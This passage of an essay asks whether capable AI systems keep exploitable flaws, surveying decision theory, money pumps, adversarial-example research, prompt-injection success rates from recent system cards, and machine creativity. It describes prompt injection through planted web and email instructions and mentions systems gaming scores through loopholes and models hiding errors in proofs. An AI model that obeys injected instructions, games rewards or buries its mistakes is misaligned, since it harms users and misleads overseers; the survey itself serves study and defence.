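An agent that always pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Its average loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average. Casper discusses a similar case called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". A causal agent refuses because it sees that paying can't prevent a scandal.

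Casper also gives an example in which a causal agent loses money without anyone predicting its choice. In the example, smoking does not cause cancer. A smoker gains one point of utility if she lacks a certain lesion and loses one if she has it. Over three-quarters of smokers have the lesion, but fewer than a quarter of non-smokers do.

An agent who follows causal decision theory and thinks she probably lacks the lesion will smoke. She then takes her choice as evidence that she probably has the lesion, and accepts a bet that wins her half a point if she has it and loses her one and a half if she doesn't. Smoking gives her −1 with the lesion and 1 without it, so she loses half a point overall in either case. The bookmaker needs to know only the statistics to set up this bet.

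She loses because she makes the two decisions separately. If she considered them together, she would see that she could end up at zero by not smoking and not betting. This flaw is easier to correct than the one in Omega's game, since an agent can avoid it by planning two steps ahead.

### Whether the losing agent is irrational

Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether agents in such cases make a mistake. Most of the debate concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers the agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

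*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains each side's reasoning. Evidential decision theorists take one box, because it would be good news to learn that they had left the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and taking both gives them $1,000 more whatever the second box contains. They think they win less because the predictor has decided to reward people who choose irrationally, not because they chose badly, and that someone who finds the second box empty never had a chance to take a million dollars from it.

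Casper judges a decision theory by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance, though he acknowledges that others dispute this standard. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because an agent would rather be the sort that takes one box. But he also mentions a case in which a powerful being destroys any agent that uses a particular decision theory. The being could target any theory, so doing badly in a specially designed situation is not always a sign of bad reasoning.

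This dispute matters less for exploitation than it might seem. A person who picks both boxes in Newcomb's problem loses no money and leaves at least $1,000 richer. In Omega's game, however, the causal agent keeps handing over a dollar that it wanted to keep. That is a loss by the agent's own aims, even if every single choice was rational.

The dispute matters more for the claim that the flaw would last. An agent convinced it had chosen correctly would have no reason to change its mind once the boxes were in front of it, but it would have one before the game began. Casper points out that a causal decision theorist would, if it could, rewrite its own source code to abandon the theory before facing Newcomb's problem. The rewrite would cause the predictor to expect a different choice and fill the second box, which is a good effect even by causal standards.

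Casper accepts that flaws of this kind may be unstable. A system might fix some of them by learning about them, and most would by default disappear if it designed a successor, because it could build one without them. He hypothesizes that such flaws can persist, but these are reasons to doubt that they would persist in a system that understood decision theory and could change itself. The system would also have to change in time, because an agent that first heard about Newcomb's problem after the predictor had filled the boxes would, by its own reasoning, gain nothing from changing.

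### Money pumps and the pressure towards consistency

Preferences, like decision theories, can be exploitable. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a pear, the pear for an orange, and the orange for the original apple, collecting a cent each time. The agent ends up with the same apple and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump.

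Casper describes a money pump that exploits an agent's beliefs about money. The agent holds one of two sealed envelopes. Each contains at least $8, and one contains twice as much as the other. If its envelope contains X dollars, the agent might reason that the other is equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, for an average of 1.25X. Since X is at least 8, switching seems to gain it at least $2 on average, so the agent pays $1 to switch. By the same reasoning, it then pays another dollar to switch back.

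The mistake is to assume that the two possibilities are equally likely whatever X is. If the agent had any reasonable expectation about how much money people put in envelopes, a large X would suggest that it already held the better one. An agent could also avoid the trap by noticing that the situation is symmetrical, or that after two switches it has its first envelope back and has paid $2.

Cases like these are the basis for coherence arguments about what capable agents will be like. An agent that can lose money for nothing is failing by its own aims, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. A very capable agent should notice the inconsistency and fix it, and would end up choosing as if it were maximising a single measure of value, which economists call a utility function. If so, traders could not exploit inconsistencies in its preferences to take its money.

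Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that there is some pressure towards consistency but doubts that it always produces it. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. If it pays a cent for each improvement and swaps equally good fruits for free, the change reduces its losses from three cents per cycle to two, but it can still be exploited as a money pump.

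Grace thinks repairs like this are probably less common than ones that help, though she isn't sure. She also points out that consistently maximising a utility function takes more computation than any physical system could manage, so every real agent falls short of it. Some systems may be under no pressure to become consistent. A household robot that ran on a very large number of fixed rules linking situations to movements could tidy a house reliably without ever examining its own preferences. We would need experiments to find out how quickly a given system would become consistent.

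Another criticism is that an agent can avoid exploitation without consistent preferences. The agent with the apple could see where the three trades lead and refuse the first one. Defenders of money-pump arguments have designed longer sequences of offers to exploit agents that look ahead, and philosophers still disagree about how much these prove.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems people usually cite do not show that every agent without a utility function will end up worse off than it needed to be. He focuses especially on agents whose preferences have gaps. Suppose someone can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, even when either comes with an extra $10. A trader might persuade her to swap Rome plus $10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome alone, which leaves her $10 worse off. She can prevent this by never choosing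 anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she can accept Oslo but will then refuse Rome without the $10.

Grace's and Thornley's criticisms affect the immunity claim differently. If Grace is right, a capable system might still be exploitable after trying to repair its preferences. If Thornley is right, it might not need to repair them, because a rule about which trades to refuse could protect it despite the gaps in its preferences.

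## Whether more capable language models have fewer exploitable flaws

Experiments are needed to find out how quickly a system loses its flaws as it becomes more capable. Researchers have run many on one kind of flaw, the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial inputs. Understanding something about why training leaves such flaws makes the results easier to interpret.

### Useful but fragile signals

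Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial inputs can exploit real patterns in the data. Researchers had mostly treated these inputs as accidents caused by noise in the training data or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Developers usually train an image classifier only to be accurate, so it learns to use anything in a picture that helps predict the label. A cat's ears help, but so might a faint texture that people don't notice. Someone who can change each pixel only slightly can't remove the ears, but may be able to replace the texture with one typical of dogs.

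Ilyas and colleagues define these ideas for a classifier that chooses between two labels, +1 and −1. A feature f gives each image x a number. It is useful if that number tends to agree with the correct label y, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging change δ that an attacker may make:

- useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0
- robust: E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust, so it doesn't push a network to rely on ears rather than texture.

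To show that fragile features carry real information, the researchers made hardly visible changes to small photographs from ten classes, so that a standard network misread each one as a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled every photograph with the network's wrong answer, so that dogs were labelled as ships and frogs as cats. A new network trained on this collection still classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all the pictures of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible features would misclassify ordinary photographs. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7%.

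They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training photographs to keep only the features a robust network relied on. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a network that resisted attacks much better. The weakness therefore came largely from the data, combined with the goal of accuracy.

An image altered to fool one network often fools another that somebody else trained, because both have learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled photographs.

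Fragile features don't explain every failure. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Such a bug might disappear the next time developers train the model, but a successor trained on similar data for the same goal will probably learn the same fragile features.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

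In some tasks, a classifier can't be both as accurate as possible and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model.

Suppose a classifier has to work out whether a hidden label is +1 or −1 from 901 measurements. One is a strong signal, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 900 are weak signals. Each has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a variance of 1, so it has the same sign as the label only about 54% of the time. The average of the 900 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or about 0.033. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

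If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2, the average of the weak signals moves from 0.1 in the right direction to 0.1 in the wrong one, even though the shift is small compared with the random variation in each signal. A classifier that relies on this average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong signal only moves from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that relies on it alone is still right 95% of the time.

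No cleverer rule can avoid this. Suppose a classifier is right in 99 of every 100 untouched cases. The strong signal is misleading in five of them, and the classifier can afford only one mistake, so it must side with the weak signals in at least four of the five. After the attack, the other 95 cases look just like those five, with the strong signal pointing one way and the weak signals the other. The classifier will side with the weak signals in at least four-fifths of these as well, so it gets at most 19 right. In general,

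accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p),

where δ is now the classifier's error rate on untouched cases and p is the reliability of the strong signal. A classifier that is 96% accurate can keep at most 76% under attack, and one that settles for 95% can keep all of it.

In this task, gaining the last few points of accuracy does introduce a weakness, as the compensation claim requires, but giving up less than five points removes it. The theorem also assumes that no signal in the task is both fully reliable and hard to alter. If the strong signal were always right, the conflict between accuracy and robustness would disappear. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar tasks in which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one and only adversarial training produces the robust one.

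On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when the network trained on the full set. The conflict between accuracy and robustness can therefore arise outside their invented task, but it doesn't arise every time a system improves.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

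Other theorems seem to go further and show that every classifier can be fooled. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. On an ordinary globe, the strip within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of the equator covers about 10% of the northern hemisphere, but on a sphere in 1,001 dimensions it covers more than 99%. If a classifier gives a different label to each hemisphere, nearly every point is therefore within 0.1 radians of the other label.

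Choosing a boundary with a different shape doesn't help. For any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half the sphere, the chance that a random example is either misclassified already or within a step ε of another label is at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V is the class's density at its densest point divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. A class that fills one hemisphere evenly has V = 2. For that class, with 1,001 dimensions and a step of 0.1, the formula gives 99.2%. Shafahi and colleagues prove similar results for images, where each pixel counts as one or more dimensions.

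If a class is packed tightly enough, V is so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection, that natural images may lie far from the boundaries of the region a network assigns to their class. Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged pictures of handwritten digits with colour photographs that had about the same number of dimensions. The photographs were much easier to attack, which suggests that the variety of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

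The theorems also count any small change that alters the label, even if the label ought to change. For example, a classifier that always names the correct hemisphere has many "adversarial examples" near the equator, although it never makes a mistake. The theorems also assume that the classifier must label every input and can't answer "don't know". They show that a damaging change exists, but finding it may take more computing power than any attacker has. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a small change.

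These results don't tell us much about language models. Someone who attacks an agent through a web page can add whole paragraphs and doesn't need to keep the change imperceptible, which makes the attack easier than the theorems assume. But many tasks have exact answers that should change when the input does. Changing one digit of a sum should change the total, so it is no sign of weakness when two inputs that are close together have different answers. We have to measure whether language models become harder to exploit as they improve.

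### Whether larger models resist attacks better

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how well models of different sizes withstood attacks. They tested ten Pythia models, with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most tasks were simple judgments, such as whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it, so that ordinary errors would not be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

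Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size generally helped less in the Qwen2.5 family.

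*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Of three versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the one with 3 billion was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as the models got larger.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They also coped better when the researchers changed the attack somewhat after training, but no model of any size reliably resisted an attack that had changed more. Similarly, KataGo's defences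 against one kind of ring often failed against another.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power each side needed to hold the attack success rate at 2%. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to get back to 2%. If both sides keep doubling, then, attacks succeed more often. However, attacks also required more computing power as the models grew. If that trend continued far enough, attacking a large model with adversarial training would take more computing power than defending it.

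That extrapolation is the most favorable result here for the immunity claim, but it goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from models that are small by the standards of 2026, a few known attacks, and mostly tasks with two possible answers. It also holds only if developers keep using adversarial training. The experiments do not support the idea that increasing model size alone makes models robust.

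### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They had reason to try a new approach, since Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on such attacks, had said that his field had written "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere" (quoted in the paper).

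In one set of tests, a model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put more effort into the passage, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another test, the model answered questions using a web page in which researchers had planted misleading instructions. Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

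The researchers hadn't trained the models to resist these attacks. Longer reasoning also made the models better at ordinary problems, so in this case ability and robustness improved together, which is the opposite of what the compensation claim predicts.

Longer reasoning made little difference when it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules, since thinking harder can't settle a question that the rules leave open. Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break its rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They succeeded at every level, but needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest level (22.6 on average) as at the lowest (11.0). The middle three levels took about 16.

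Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also helps smaller models that anyone can download. But if outsiders can see or use the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One possible reason is that each extra step is another chance to include something it shouldn't. If each step had a one in a thousand chance of doing so, a hundred steps would contain at least one such slip about 10% of the time, and a thousand steps about 63% of the time.

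*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the extra reasoning helps most when the attack resembles material from the model's training, so models that are already fairly robust gain more from it than models that aren't. Model size did not explain the pattern. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning adds to the effect of adversarial training but can't replace it.

### Prompt injection rates in 2025 and 2026

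Prompt injection is a better test of exploitable weaknesses than most of these experiments because it makes an agent fail at its own aims. AI companies now publish the attacks' success rates in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Rival models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

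If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was much lower, so some targets must have been far more resistant than others. An average rate therefore obscures the difference between situations where the model is quite safe and those where a persistent attacker will probably get through. The second kind fits the definition of an exploitable weakness much better than an occasional random slip would.

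By July 2026, Anthropic was using a newer and broader test. It developed the test with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and dropped an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. TechFeed reports that the new test has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, the use of software tools and the control of a graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5:

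| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

An attacker's chance of succeeding in a single attempt fell within a few months from 0.5% against Opus 4.8 to 0.2% against Opus 5. Other results suggest that greater capability alone did not produce this improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but almost exactly as easy to attack, and an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against it as against Opus 5. Differences that large between leading models suggest that robustness depends heavily on what each company trains for.

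Anthropic ran the comparison and did best in it, so the result calls for some caution, although outsiders helped build the test. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 results from another test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 also ranked first. It failed 10.7% of the time, compared with 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's own tests show how much the ranking can depend on the type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August 2026 update in which an automated attacker, itself a trained model, tried to mislead the three versions of GPT-5.6. When it placed instructions in material the model was reading, it succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three, was the easiest to attack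 in this test, whereas it did better than the other versions in Anthropic's comparison. When the attacker posed as a user and gave Sol instructions directly, it succeeded in only about 0.05% of attempts.

The setting can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Someone who saw only the coding result would have greatly overestimated the model's safety.

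Agents that use a web browser have improved the most. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* compares Claude models in 129 test environments. With reasoning on and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5% with reasoning on and to zero with it off, so longer reasoning did not help here. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

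Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the model has no flaw. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent would meet, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests left out, as the retrained attackers did against KataGo, rather than sampling at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

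A low failure rate can also allow a lot of damage when attacks are easy to repeat. Someone who sends a thousand poisoned emails to agents with a 0.2% failure rate will succeed twice on average. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier Anthropic result, in which an attacker that adapted its approach succeeded 1% of the time, as a meaningful risk. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

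These figures support the claim that exploitable flaws persist in the models of 2026, since attackers still succeed against every model in the comparison. They don't support the stronger claim that robustness always lags equally far behind capability, because attackers' success rates have fallen quickly where a company has worked to reduce them. Falling rates alone don't establish that a model is immune, though.

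### Uneven ability

Language models sometimes fail on a simple variant of a task that they otherwise do well. This flaw differs from obeying planted instructions, but an opponent might be able to exploit it too. Chess is a convenient way to test for it, because rotating a board without pawns by 180 degrees doesn't change the value of the position.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 pawnless chess positions and a rotated version of each. They counted a model's two evaluations as consistent if they differed by at most three pawns, roughly the value of a knight. The best model was consistent on only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly claimed that the rotated position was illegal. An average over only the answered pairs would have hidden most of these failures, because for one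 model it would have covered just 32 of the 500 pairs.

This result is less dramatic than it looks because the models had not mastered the original task. Even the most accurate model's evaluations differed from those of the chess program Stockfish by more than three pawns on average. The rotated positions were also strange, since the researchers made random moves and then removed all the pawns. On four other tests, such as swapping the colours of the pieces, more accurate models were generally more consistent. That suggests inconsistency shrinks as ability grows, though the study compared models of roughly the same date and can't show a trend over time.

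Dedicated chess programs offer a clearer case of a flaw that more search removes. Earlier researchers found that Stockfish gave contradictory evaluations of many equivalent positions. According to Hu and colleagues, a later study repeated the work with deeper searches and found that the contradictions for each position disappeared beyond some depth. KataGo's misjudgment of rings was much more persistent, sometimes remaining even after a billion visits.

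Howe and colleagues also tested models on an even simpler task, in which a model has to say which of two words is longer. The largest Pythia model was more accurate than the smallest on ordinary examples, with at least 96% correct compared with about 88%, but it was no harder to attack.

An opponent can exploit uneven ability only if the system has no other way to get the answer. A language model that misjudges rotated chess positions can run a chess program, and one that miscounts letters can write code to count them. To benefit, the opponent would have to find a weakness that the model doesn't notice and exploit it before the model checks its work.

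### Whether people are any different

People seem much harder to fool with slightly altered images than computers are, but they aren't immune. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people looked at images that computers had misread and guessed which labels the computers had chosen. They did well above chance for most of the images. This shows that people can often see what misled the computers, but it doesn't show that people misread the images themselves.

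Other experiments tested whether such images change what people see. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people images for less than a tenth of a second and found that changes designed to fool several vision systems also made people's answers less accurate. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People tended to choose the version altered to look like a cat to a machine, even when the picture showed something else. The effect was much weaker in people than in networks but went in the same direction, so human vision apparently makes some use of the same faint patterns.

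Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may be more robust than neural networks partly because they ignore fragile signals, and that this may be why networks now beat people on some image tests. If so, human vision sacrifices a little accuracy for a lot of robustness, and developers could make the same tradeoff.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers can copy a network, read its weights and try millions of images on it, but they can't do this to a person. If they could, they might find images that fooled people far more reliably. People also fall for forged letters and false stories without any such research. A bank clerk who rejected 998 of every 1,000 fraudulent requests would be considered careful, but her employer would still limit how much she could transfer alone.

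Copies of a language model share the same weights, so an attack that works on one will often work on all of them until the developer fixes the flaw. A fraudster who deceives one clerk, by contrast, has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious or may have heard about the first case.

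## Whether machines lack creativity, and whether that can be exploited

Researchers found the flaws in KataGo and in language models by attacking them. People who expect AI to have a fatal flaw usually expect it to lack some human quality, and creativity is probably the oldest candidate. The claim has two parts: machines can't come up with anything new, and people could beat them because of it. Either part could be true without the other.

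### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought this could include more than arithmetic. She suggested that the machine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form, though the ideas would still come from people.

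Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had simply seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself. He added that the Engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital computer, so it could have originated something if any of them can. He answered the complaint that a machine never does anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed a teacher planted. He answered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

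The last reply is weak as it stands, since a pocket calculator can surprise anyone who is bad at arithmetic. Turing gives a better answer when he explains the mistake behind the complaint. People tend to assume that knowing a fact means knowing everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but players are still discovering their consequences after centuries. A machine that only follows rules can therefore produce results its makers didn't foresee.

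Turing also thought people find the objection convincing because they have seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and conclude that all machines must be like that.

The philosopher Margaret Boden made the question easier to test by distinguishing three kinds of creativity. The first is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poet does with a new image. The second is exploring an established style or set of rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. The third is transforming the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries. Someone who says machines aren't creative should be able to say which of these they can't do.

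### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In 1989 an interviewer told Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, that two leading grandmasters had lost to computers, and asked whether a computer would one day be champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he said, according to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. He thought no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which he took to include intuition and imagination.

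Garry Kasparov lost the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue on 10 February 1996. During the game, the computer sacrificed a pawn, a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". The sacrifice damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board, but he could see no forced way for the computer to win the pawn back. He had believed that computers couldn't judge the long-term effects of such changes.

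Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would recover the pawn six moves later, so for the program the move was not a sacrifice. The program judged individual positions crudely and had nothing like his sense that the black pawns were loose. It didn't need that sense here, because it could search deeply enough to find what the loose pawns would lead to.

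Kasparov still won the match, with three wins, two draws and that one loss. In the last five games he avoided giving the computer a definite goal to calculate towards, such as winning a piece or attacking the king. Without a concrete aim, he wrote, the program "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". He could work out its priorities and adjust his play, but the computer couldn't adapt to him in the same way. The weakness was fully exploitable, because he found it during the match and used it in game after game. Hardly anyone else could have done so, since few people played well enough to resist Deep Blue for that long.

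Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. IBM's team had roughly doubled its speed and worked with grandmasters to improve how it judged positions. Kasparov again tried quiet, unusual play, which worked in the first game. In the second, the computer passed up a chance to win pawns and instead strengthened its control of the board. This seemed so unlike a machine that Kasparov suspected human help. The match alone doesn't prove that the weakness had gone, because six games are a small sample and Kasparov resigned the second in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn. Later results are clearer. In 2006 a commercial program beat the next undisputed world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game, and programs have become much stronger since then.

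Kasparov was right that Deep Blue lacked imagination, but wrong to conclude that it couldn't find the moves that people find through imagination. It made up for the lack by calculating more. Still, lacking a faculty can make a machine weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Stockfish now includes a neural network that evaluates positions at a glance, rather as Kasparov did, and that it would play worse without one.

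The 1996 match also supports a limited version of the persistence claim. A machine already stronger than nearly everyone had a flaw that an expert could exploit, and the flaw was related to what critics said machines lacked. But the flaw faded as programs improved. KataGo's trouble with rings has lasted much longer, so we can't reliably predict how long a weakness will last from how long another one did.

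### Moves and proofs that people had not found

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver, who led the project, in which he recalls that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move helped win the game. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

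Move 37 is a clear case of exploration in Boden's sense, since AlphaGo found something unfamiliar without changing the rules of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver says it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then abandoned some of them for new ones of its own, which professionals now study. That comes closer to transformation, because it changed what experts consider good style.

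*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 such cases, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved. They include a poker program that beat champions with unusually large bets, and designs for quantum optics experiments that looked impossible until researchers confirmed them. In other cases a system found a loophole, such as a way to get a high score without doing the intended task. These cases show that trial-and-error learning can produce ideas that nobody gave the machine. The collection was selected for surprising results, so it can't show how often they happen.

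Mathematics offers a harder test, since a proof is either correct or not. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a result on Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible. OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked the proof and that the model was a general one, not specially trained for this problem. Some caution was reasonable, because people had recently criticised the company for exaggerating an earlier model's part in solving other Erdős problems.

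In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, found by an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding them cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's usual prices. Each result comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct over how it handled the release, which can be a serious charge even if the proofs are correct.

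On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers a separate problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems, though OpenAI left out results it considered too minor.

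Checking has only just begun. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error, which ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but they include only the problems people found within days. An advisory group of mathematicians said the collection includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it hasn't endorsed the findings. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, which make a hidden error in the reasoning very unlikely. People still have to confirm that each formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original question.

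Proofs are harder to trust without a formal version. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems tried ten research problems, with mixed results. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt complains that models bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, or cite a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is.

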